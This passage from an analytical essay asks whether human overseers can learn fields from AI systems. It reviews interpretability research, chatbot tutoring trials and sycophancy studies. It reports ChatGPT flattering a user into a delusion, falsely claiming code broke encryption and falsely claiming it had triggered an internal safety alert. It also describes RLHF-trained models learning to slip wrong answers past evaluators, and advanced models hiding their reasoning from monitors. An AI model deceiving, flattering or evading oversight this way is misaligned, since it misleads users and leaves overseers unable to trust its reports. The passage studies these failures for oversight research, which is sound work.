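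A learner's existing concepts can nevertheless help to reveal that one is missing. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a person who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two distances, one to the North Pole and one to the South Pole. Moving towards one pole takes this traveller away from the other. If the traveller descends below the surface of what is really a sphere, however, both distances shrink together. Until the traveller has the concept of depth, this makes no sense. Parisini and colleagues say that a hidden concept frustrates two known ones when

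sign of the link between the known concepts ≠ product of the signs of their links with the hidden concept

The two distances oppose each other, so the sign on the left is negative. Each distance shrinks as depth increases, so the right-hand side is a negative times a negative, which is positive. In 50 simulations of each kind of world, the measure of frustration was significantly higher for the round Earth than for the flat one. A simpler measure that ignored how much each concept mattered to the task did not distinguish between them.

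Parisini and colleagues tested computer models, not people, and their measure requires access to a network's activations. The idea is still useful to an overseer. If an AI system's recommendations keep improving two things that should trade off against each other, the overseer has reason to ask what else the AI is taking into account, even if nobody has a name for it yet.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

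Schut and colleagues chose to teach the grandmasters through examples alone, because they thought an accurate description of a new concept might require a new language. Grandmasters discuss games using words such as "fork" and "pin", which chess players worked out together over years of play. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need to coin similar words for the concepts that machines use.

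One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary English could explain any concept. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible, but point out that without the word "house", people would have to repeat the description every time they mentioned one, and could not make compounds such as "houseboat". Others expect machine concepts to become more like human ones as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this may have been true while machines were catching up with people, but that the concepts of machines that surpass people will become less like human ones.

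Their best argument is that existing words can encourage people to assume a machine's concept is the same as their own. Researchers once found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. A new word would remind people that the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from theirs. Likewise, an invented name for "brittle" power-grid schedules would prompt an overseer to ask what the name meant.

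Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, a small open model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent this word. Most of their experiments taught the model human ideas, such as varied answers, but one started from Gemma's own judgments. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question out of 5, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The word should then mean "good" in Gemma's sense. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

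A person can learn something about Gemma's standards this way. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in Gemma's sense, the model wrote an effusive one, but it refused to write one that was extremely not good. The word alone isn't enough to show how Gemma uses it, so the person has to work that out from a series of examples, as the grandmasters did.

In later experiments, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also asked the model, Gemma, to define its new words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, they trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. To check a definition, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The new words reproduced 92 per cent of the intended change on average, compared with 83 per cent for Gemma's longer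 definitions and only 25 per cent for the first synonym it offered.

These definitions can work on a machine without informing a person. Gemma's definition of the word for wrong answers was a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers, often with truncated sentences or random characters. Someone who read this would expect gibberish and might not suspect a fluent but false answer. Hewitt and colleagues had also trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, and one of the synonyms Gemma gave for it was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, the median also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

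This is a warning for overseers who rely on an AI's definitions, because an AI may define a term honestly, use it consistently and even agree about it with another model, while the definition conveys nothing useful to a human reader. The experiments were small and used a small model, and nearly all the concepts were ones that people already had. The most alien concept was a preference for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, and Hewitt and colleagues taught it to Gemma, not to a person.

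### A machine that teaches by conversation

Collins learned physics by talking with physicists. They noticed what he had misunderstood, and he could ask them about it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that AI systems should teach people in roughly this way. In agentic interpretability, a language model keeps track of what the user knows and finds confusing, and uses this to decide what to explain next. The user should come to understand the model better as a result. Most other research on how models work is what they call inspective, meaning that researchers examine the model's internals without its help.

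Kim and colleagues extend the grandmaster experiment with a thought experiment. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play. It would then introduce a new concept, which they name super_chess_37, through puzzles designed for that player, and answer questions along the way. Kim and colleagues report no trial with human learners, and they explain why one would be hard to run. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one, and researchers can't easily separate the effect of the teaching from the effect of the pupil.

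Kim and colleagues also warn that the method may be unsuitable for high-stakes safety work if a model might be deceptive, and they recommend inspective methods for such cases. A deceptive model could leave out important facts about its own behaviour without the conversation showing any sign of it. The warning applies to the overseer, whose work is high-stakes and whose teacher is also the system that needs checking. A teacher who knows in detail what a pupil doesn't know can teach better, but could also use that knowledge to choose falsehoods the pupil wouldn't notice. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that scientists have an advantage because nature isn't trying to deceive them. Someone who learns about nature only through an AI system loses that advantage unless the system is honest.

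They suggest a partial remedy, which they compare to surgery on an awake patient. Researchers would switch off or amplify parts of the model while asking it to explain what had changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. This would give teacher and learner something outside the conversation that both can check, as Davidson thought two speakers needed. But the method requires access to the model's internals and people who know how to interpret them, so an overseer could hardly do it alone.

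Conversation has another drawback, which Kim and colleagues discuss as an objection to their proposal. Inspective research usually produces an artefact, such as a diagram or a list of influential training examples, that other people can examine, criticise and eventually agree about. A private conversation produces no such artefact. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, and that people can help improve it.

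A written summary would help, because a specialist in a neighbouring field could read it and notice something odd. But the teacher writes it, so it is likely to leave out whatever the lesson left out. Outsiders may also find it hard to follow. In the drawing experiments by Fay and colleagues, outsiders had more trouble with signs developed by an isolated pair than with signs developed by a group, and a model that adapts to one pupil will encourage similar private shorthand. An overseer who wanted outside criticism would do better to keep the whole conversation, including the questions that went badly.

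### Do the machine's explanations help?

Many models can already explain themselves in words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that human Go players improved after AlphaGo's unconventional play, and expects learning to become easier now that models can justify their moves in English. Whether the explanations help is a separate question, and the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a way to answer it in 1988. He distinguished three standards for machine learning:

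- **Weak** machine learning improves a system's own performance as it receives more data.
- **Strong** machine learning must also express what the system has learned in symbols that people can read.
- **Ultra-strong** machine learning must teach people, so that they do better on new problems than they would after studying the examples by themselves.

King revives this scale as a goal for AI systems that do science. Researchers can test the ultra-strong standard by comparing two groups of people:

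benefit of explanation = average score with the machine's explanation − average score after studying alone

The grandmaster experiment can't show whether AlphaZero meets this standard, because it had no comparison group that studied only the puzzles. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for explanations written by language models.

Ai and colleagues taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit. Exactly one component is broken, and the learner must choose which test to perform first. A good test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible, so that either result eliminates about half. Ai and colleagues measured the information from a test by entropy, using the formula that Richie and colleagues applied to gestures, but with *p* as the share of possible faults in the smaller group. With eight possible faults, a test that splits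 them four and four gives 1 bit, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. Participants scored from 0 to 1 on each problem, depending on how their choice compared with the best available test.

A program first learned this strategy from a few example circuits and expressed it as formal rules. Language models translated the rules into English and combined the translations into explanations. Three models then scored the explanations, including two that had also written some of them. They rated these explanations above hand-made ones that had taught people other skills in earlier studies. Before using any, Ai and colleagues checked the top quarter themselves. For one of the three lessons, they found that some high-scoring explanations made a critical error because they ignored the structure of the circuit. Ai and colleagues caught the error because they already understood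 circuits, but an overseer whose only source was the AI would not have that understanding.

They recruited 150 people and excluded 6 who took too long. Of the remaining 144, 40 studied alone, 62 read the generated explanations and 42 read short explanations by human experts. Everyone received visual feedback while learning. The participants then attempted five problems about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well on all 15. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to the scores in any of the three areas (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

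Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on the first problem. Those who had read the experts' explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those who had studied alone. They also did better than those who had read the generated explanations, which gave no advantage over studying alone. This analysis was exploratory and divided the participants in several ways, so the result needs repeating. A plausible cause is that the experts stated the main rule briefly, while the generated explanations were longer and better organised. Earlier studies had found that an explanation can do harm if it is harder to follow than the problem.

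The models that wrote these explanations, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are nearly two years old, and today's models might write better ones. Participants also read a fixed text and couldn't ask questions, so the trial doesn't test the kind of teaching Kim and colleagues have in mind. But the task was much easier than the overseer's, because people already understand the strategy of halving the possibilities and experts were available to check the lesson. Even so, people learned nothing measurable from explanations that other models rated highly.

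### Choosing a move and arguing about it

Of the two experiments with human learners, one measured whether people chose the right chess continuation, and the other whether they chose the right diagnostic test. Neither scored how well people discussed the subject or judged claims, so neither measured interactional expertise. The grandmasters were in almost the opposite position to Collins, because they acquired a little of AlphaZero's practice but had no shared language for arguing with it about that practice.

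The ability to predict an AI is connected to the ability to oversee it. Someone who can predict what a system will do in new cases has probably understood something about it, and prediction may be one of the few ways to test a learner when no human practitioner can judge. But an overseer must sometimes disagree with the AI and be right, and the grandmaster experiment could not record that, because a perfect score would mean choosing AlphaZero's move every time.

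Schut and colleagues could have replaced AlphaZero's solution in some puzzles with a plausible but inferior one, and asked the grandmasters which solutions to reject and why. They did collect written comments, and the grandmaster who discussed the queen move named the squares it protected and the pawn advance it prepared. People talk this way when they understand a plan and could criticise it. However, the comment relies entirely on the language of human chess, and the researchers didn't score it.

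As an improvement, Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves on each puzzle and see how AlphaZero replies. A player could then challenge AlphaZero without words. For example, a player who thought moving the bishop directly to e3 was just as good could play it and find out what went wrong. This is much better than receiving another verdict, because the player can follow the consequences on the board and decide whether they refute the idea. Collins pressed Barish about noise in a similar way.

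The value of such an exchange depends on whether the learner understands the reason for a move or only remembers the move. A grandmaster who remembers that AlphaZero tends to put its bishop on g5 can imitate it, but one who understands why Black's pawn had to advance would also know what to object to if AlphaZero sacrificed its queen in a similar position with that pawn still on its starting square.

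## What happens when people learn from one AI and nobody else checks?

Allan Brooks could not test the mathematics he learned from ChatGPT the way a grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can try another on the board. Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, had never finished high school. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to the chatbot, and came to believe that together they had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He later gave reporters his entire conversation history. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (New York Times, 2025) analysed more than 3,000 pages of it, in which Brooks had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

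### Three weeks of chronoarithmics

The conversation began on 6 May, when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a song about its digits. It moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks this is where the chatbot's tone began to change from fairly accurate to flattering.

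Brooks also had a vague idea about what he called temporal math. Logicians already had a subject called temporal logic, so he asked ChatGPT to help name his idea. Futurism reports that they chose "chronoarithmics", which ChatGPT praised for its "strong, clear identity", and that it then asked whether he was ready to start framing the core principles. Hewitt and colleagues hope that new words will remind people that they don't yet understand a machine's concept. But for Brooks, the new word probably made a loose idea sound like an established subject.

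According to chronoarithmics, numbers "emerge" over time rather than being static. ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory could help with logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics. The New York Times asked the mathematician Terence Tao whether it had any merit. Tao was not persuaded, and said that the work mixed the precise meanings of mathematical terms with informal ones. A mathematician would notice this quickly, but Brooks was learning the terms from a chatbot that misused them.

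Brooks did ask for proof. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to attack encryption, and when these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. It also claimed to be working on the problem while he slept, which it could not do. Brooks didn't know enough to tell that these reports described practice that hadn't taken place, so he mistook them for contact with practice.

Brooks also asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. He first did so at midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, when he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks's repeated checks closely match Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that its reports are true.

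Brooks's best friend, Louis, told him that he might be onto something, and several friends got caught up in the excitement, but none of them could judge the mathematics. Brooks also sent messages drafted by ChatGPT to computer security professionals and government agencies. The only reply came from a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. Specialists commonly ignore work that looks unpromising, and a member of the field would have taken their silence as a negative judgment. ChatGPT told Brooks that people weren't responding because his findings were so serious. He was now relying on ChatGPT to interpret other people's reactions as well as to teach him the subject.

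The silence still bothered Brooks. He asked ChatGPT again whether it had all been a hallucination, and it answered that the work was sound. So he described the discoveries to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at his job. Gemini rated the chance that they were true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it said the discoveries were false.

The New York Times tested whether Gemini was simply the better chatbot by giving parts of the conversation, each of fewer than 20 messages, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asking for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. According to the newspaper, Gemini helped Brooks because it received the whole story in a single message and had not helped build it. The same explanation would apply to a human colleague who came in late.

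Brooks even tried to report ChatGPT's behaviour through ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT's response especially troubled Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whose analysis of the transcript Fortune (2025) covered. According to Futurism, ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI. When Brooks asked for evidence, it told him that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical internal alert, but both statements were false.

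How much this should worry an overseer depends partly on whether Brooks was ill. He had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use mattered. His own therapist, who met him in July, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. If Vasan is right, a well-rested overseer with ordinary working hours is less likely to go through what Brooks did. But whether or not he was manic, his reality checks failed because he addressed all of them to ChatGPT.

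### Are newer models safer teachers?

Brooks is one of many people who report such experiences. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of mania or psychosis (NPR, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, in one of a group of lawsuits over mental health crises and deaths.

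*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. About half of them had developed pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. Averaged across the participants, more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user excessively. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. They often rephrased something the user had said, extended it a little and then said it was very important.

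A learner would find this pattern hard to resist, because good teachers also rephrase a pupil's clumsy idea in better language. The pupil can't easily tell whether the teacher has found something valuable in the idea or only improved the wording. The percentages are approximate, because another AI model labelled the messages and agreed with the human majority 77.9 per cent of the time. They also come from people who had suffered harm, so they don't measure how often ordinary conversations follow this pattern.

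Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 such users to newer models. One measure was how often the replies endorsed delusions or misrepresented the chatbot as sentient or more capable than it was. GPT-5.4's replies did so 15.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o when the researchers ran it again on the same passages. The rate in the original replies was 86.2 per cent, but this is a less fair comparison because the researchers had deliberately chosen passages where the original chatbot behaved badly. Not every model had improved as much as GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1 per cent.

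Longer conversations made the problem worse. An extra 100 messages of history raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved this way. Collins needed years of conversation to learn physics. If an overseer spent years talking to one AI system, this effect would have far more time to work than it had in any of these tests.

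The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are behind the best ones of December 2026. Every model received the original transcript, including the earlier chatbot's flattery, so the scores measure how well it could recover a conversation that had already gone wrong. A newer model might have kept the conversation from going wrong in the first place.

### A perfectly rational pupil

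ChatGPT might have misled even a more careful person. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a learner who never makes a mistake in reasoning, and found that she can still become certain of something false.

The learner wants to know whether a claim is true and starts out undecided. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a probability of 3/5 of pointing towards the truth, and reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one makes whichever report best supports what she has just said, whether or not it is true. The learner assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she updates her beliefs like this:

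- if the report supports the false view, new odds on the false view = old odds × 3/2
- if the report supports the true view, new odds on the false view = old odds × 2/3

If she starts at even odds, she becomes over 99 per cent certain of the false view once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, since 1.5 multiplied by itself 12 times is about 130. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often she reached 99 per cent. She almost never did with an impartial chatbot, but did so significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies. When it was always sycophantic, she ended up certain of the false view half the time, because the outcome depended on which opinion she happened to voice first.

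A chatbot that made up reports at random also misled the learner, but at every level it did so less often than a sycophantic one. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors that follow the learner's own opinions accumulate.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of disasters in the simulation but did not eliminate them, because a truthful sycophant can still choose which evidence to report. If the learner voices the false view, the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent, and the chatbot can report that piece whenever there is one. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the false view only 40 per cent of the time. Warning the learner that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and letting her estimate how much, also reduced disasters without eliminating them. Brooks, too, carried on after he came to suspect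 that ChatGPT was flattering him.

The simulated learner never asks anyone else or looks at the second piece of evidence herself. That is unrealistic for most people, but it closely matches the situation of an overseer who has only one source. The danger also depends on the teacher adjusting what it says to please the learner. AlphaZero doesn't choose its moves to please its opponent, but the overseer would be learning from a language model that put AlphaZero's ideas into words, and that model might well be sycophantic.

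### Ten questions about physics

Even without flattery, an AI can mislead a learner by relying on fringe papers. Collins and colleagues altered two chatbots to do this. One answered questions about gravitational waves, and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure this number but have no theory that predicts it. The table gives the two physicists' marks out of 10 for ten of the questions.

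| Question | Ordinary ChatGPT | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law of physics explain the fine-structure constant? | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Can a closed mathematical expression represent it? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Can the Madelung constant, from the physics of crystals, express it? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Can optimal packing algorithms produce it? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
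| What are gravitational waves? | 7 and 9 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Can anyone detect them? | 8 and 9 | 1 and 2 |
| Has anyone detected them? | 7 and 6 | 2 and 1 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |
| Are there other ways to detect them? | 8 and 10 | 2 and 1 |

Five of the questions about gravitational waves have yes-or-no answers, and the altered chatbot answered yes to all five, as a physicist would. It still scored no higher than 2 on any of them, because it used "gravitational waves" to mean oscillations of a gravitational field or the quantum vacuum, not of spacetime. A learner who compared only the yes-or-no answers with a physicist's would have found no difference. An overseer who checks only whether an AI's conclusions look right could miss a misunderstanding like this, and the misunderstanding might not matter until a decision depended on what the waves are.

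The chatbot failed differently on the first question about the fine-structure constant. The physicists answered that nobody knows yet. Collins and colleagues print the altered chatbot's full reply, which goes through ten explanations, including the packing of spheres, electrons as knots in spacetime and a number from chaos theory. It presents them as broad agreement that a deeper law exists. But these are rival theories, and they don't give the same number. The knot theory implies that 1 divided by the constant is about 136.85, while another paper in the collection puts it at about 137.036. If ten physicists had presented these theories at a conference, the audience would have heard them argue. A reader new to the subject had no reason to suspect from the chatbot's reply that the theories conflicted.

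Collins and colleagues tested the chatbots' answers, but nobody tried to learn physics from these chatbots. The marks therefore show how bad the lessons would have been, but not how many people would have believed them or for how long.

### Learning from summaries and explanations

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven controlled experiments with 10,462 participants, using chatbots that nobody had tampered with. People who learned about a topic from a language model's summary tended to develop shallower knowledge than people who used a web search. Some of the evidence is participants' own reports about their learning, but they also wrote advice on the topic for others. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice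 from people who had used AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to take it.

This study comes closer to testing interactional expertise than most studies of learning, because raters judged people by what they could tell somebody else. The raters weren't specialists, though, and could have been responding to style as much as substance. PsyPost also points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. They therefore had less reason to concentrate than someone who has to approve an AI's plans.

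Melumad and Yun think the difference arises because people who search the web have to find and combine sources themselves, while a summary does this for them. If they are right, a single AI could remove much of the difference by making the learner do more of this work. But people who search the web also see several authors who may contradict one another. If that is part of the benefit, one AI can't provide it just by setting exercises.

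Learners also have trouble judging how much to believe an AI. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what the models know and what people think they know, and people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

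Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right. Tao noticed the same appeal in Brooks's transcript, where ChatGPT's polished replies, often in numbered lists, looked rigorous. ChatGPT had written more than eleven words for every one of Brooks's. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, both gaps shrank. An overseer would benefit greatly from a teacher that did this reliably, but would still have to rely on the teacher's own estimate of its uncertainty. A model that is confident in a wrong answer will pass that confidence on to the overseer.

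*Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* gives some idea of how often people do more than accept an AI's answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 128,569 conversations about coding and writing, and classified each of the users' 491,685 messages by how much mental effort it showed. Users engaged with the material in some way in 31.9 per cent of messages. In 4.9 per cent, they elaborated, tested, revised or extended ideas, which Chen and colleagues call constructive engagement.

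Users' messages were constructive more often in conversations about coding (5.4 to 15.2 per cent, depending on the collection) than in those about writing (1.5 to 5.2 per cent). Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because people can run code and it produces errors. In Davidson's terms, user and model can both react to the same failing program. Users were also more constructive when the chatbot gave hints, explanations or feedback instead of only delivering what they asked for, although the study can't show which caused which.

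These figures measure how people took part in conversations, but nobody tested what they had learned. Brooks's case shows why this matters. He questioned ChatGPT's claims, added his own ideas, asked for tests and came back to the same problems for three weeks, so many of his messages would surely have counted as constructive. Engagement helps people learn from feedback, but they will learn false feedback too, perhaps more thoroughly than less engaged people would.

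### Why the tutoring trials look so different

Other experiments have found that people learn very well from a single AI. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Some studied a topic with a custom AI tutor, and others studied it in a class where students worked through problems together, a method that works better than lectures. The students with the tutor learned more than twice as much, in less time.

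The students weren't relying on the AI in the way that Brooks did, so this result supports the overseer's hope less than it first seems to. Their teachers had chosen the material, designed the tutor around the same teaching methods as the class and supplied correct solutions in advance, so that the tutor didn't have to work them out. They also knew what a right answer on the final test looked like. Each student talked to one AI, but generations of physicists had checked what it was teaching. The trial shows that an AI can pass on a community's knowledge efficiently, but it doesn't show what happens when there is no community behind the AI.

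*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a 2026 study from the University of Toronto and the Wharton School, found gains when students used AI to practise mathematics. According to the Hechinger Report, the researchers think it worked because the AI took students through their mistakes instead of just showing them a solution. A tutor can do this only if it knows what the mistake is. In school mathematics, anyone can look up the correct answer. In a field that only the AI understood, nobody else could check, and a tutor that had the wrong answer would tell students who had the right one that they were mistaken.

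The results also vary a lot. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids that used language models, with 955 students in all. On average, students who had the aids scored about half a standard deviation higher on knowledge tests, but the likely range for a new trial ran from 0.81 standard deviations worse to 1.88 better, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* reports that four larger reviews from 2025 were generally positive. An overseer needs autonomy as well as knowledge, however, and one of those reviews found that effects on learners' autonomy were smaller and more fragile than effects on knowledge.

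### What the teacher's training rewards

Physics teachers usually want their pupils to end up knowing physics. An AI system may have learned to behave differently, depending on what its developers rewarded. Many train language models partly on people's ratings of the answers, and a simple sum shows what can go wrong:

approval rate = (share of right answers × how often people approve right answers) + (share of wrong answers × how often people approve wrong answers)

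Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time, and people approve 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 64 per cent. If it learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 60 per cent of them, its approval rate rises to 72 per cent, although it is right no more often. Unless the raters can tell this apart from real improvement, training will reward it in the same way.

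*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that training a model on human-style approval can make its errors harder for people to catch. The researchers trained models this way on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and writing programs, and then had people with limited time evaluate the results. The training made people more likely to approve the answers but didn't make the answers more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on the reading questions and 18.3 per cent on the programs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead the evaluators, but they learned to get wrong answers past them, for example by writing faulty programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try.

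The models in that experiment were small by today's standards, and developers have since worked hard to reduce sycophancy, with some success, as GPT-5.4's scores suggest. But the incentive remains. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues trace sycophancy to the same kind of training, because users often give good ratings to answers they agree with and spend more time with agreeable chatbots.

An overseer who learned the subject from the AI is in a worse position than Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who hadn't learned it from the model. If developers trained the AI on the overseer's approvals, it would get better at winning that approval, and it would also have taught the overseer what a good plan looks like. Over time, the AI's lessons and plans could come to match each other while both drifted away from what works.

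One possible defence is to read a model's working notes, which, like DeepSeek-R1's, may contain objections missing from the final explanation. This defence is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

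A model may skip the notes because it no longer needs them, as a fluent reader no longer sounds out words, so their absence isn't necessarily a sign of concealment. But if the learner asks how it reached its conclusion, the model has to compose an explanation afterwards, and the learner can't check that explanation against the reasoning that produced the answer. Barish's "magic operator" couldn't fully explain himself either, but his colleagues could at least have watched which knobs he turned.

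## How could anyone test the learner when no human practitioner can judge?

Suppose an overseer has spent a year learning a field from one AI system and now talks about it fluently. When Collins became fluent in physics, he could ask physicists to mark his answers. If the AI is the field's only practitioner, it would have to be both the judge and the genuine member in an Imitation Game, so a pass would show only that the overseer talks like the AI.

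As with AlphaZero's puzzles, an overseer who had absorbed one of the AI's mistakes would gain a mark, and one who had spotted it would lose a mark, even though the overseer's job is to spot mistakes. Asking the AI to mark more strictly doesn't help, because it would only apply its mistaken belief more consistently. The right answers have to come from something other than the AI's opinion of the learner.

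### Predicting what the AI will do

One substitute is the AI's behaviour. Kim and colleagues, who proposed that AI systems should teach people through conversation, would test the learner by asking what the AI will do in new cases. They treat a machine's concept as a function of an input *x* and an output *y*:

*c* = *f*(*x*, *y*)

The concept can be familiar, such as whether the model would refuse a request, or as foreign as whether a certain unit in its network becomes active. The learner sees a new *x*, and perhaps *y*, and guesses the value of the concept. The tester compares this guess, *ĉ*, with the true value:

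score = share of new cases in which *ĉ* = *c*

For "brittle" power-grid schedules, *x* could be the forecast demand, *y* the schedule the AI proposed and *c* the AI's label for it. Nobody needs to know whether the label is good, so the test works in a field with no human practitioners if someone can query the AI. If nobody can query it, Kim and colleagues would measure whether the learner gets better at a task, such as winning chess games.

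Researchers call this kind of test simulatability. *ConSim* (2025) describes a learner who studies examples with the model's answers, then predicts the model's answers to new ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes this forward version from a counterfactual one, in which the learner sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to an altered version of that question. The counterfactual version is better for testing an overseer, because someone who understands "brittle" should know whether a schedule would still be brittle if one line carried half the load.

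Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the counterfactual version with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, now an old model. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which could well be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in riskier jobs. The comparison sounded relevant but didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

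Many volunteers did well on the easier variants just by guessing that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Without explanations, they scored 82 per cent when the variant only changed a word like "all" to "some", but 36 per cent, worse than chance, when it reversed an assumption in the question. A tester therefore has to include plenty of cases where that guess is wrong.

Trying out lessons on language models would be cheaper than using people, and Kim and colleagues suggest it as a fast, rough check, but a lesson that works on a model may do little for a person. Hong and Roth's model judges gained about 15 or 30 percentage points from the explanations, depending on the judge, while people gained 2. The models also agreed with people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time.

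A learner could also try to predict when the AI will be wrong, which is much closer to oversight. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people the kinds of question on which a model often fails, and this helped them anticipate its failures. An earlier study had found no benefit from such teaching, but it measured only how many questions the person and model got right together. The two measures can differ because someone may rightly distrust an answer without being able to find a better one. Justified distrust is enough for oversight, because an overseer can do the job by rejecting a bad plan without having to write a replacement.

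This version of the test needs a list of the AI's errors, and Stringham and colleagues compiled theirs from exam questions with known answers. They counted a pattern as worth teaching if the model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones on the questions it covered. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2 per cent. As an AI improves, its remaining errors may be too scattered to teach.

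### Predicting what will happen

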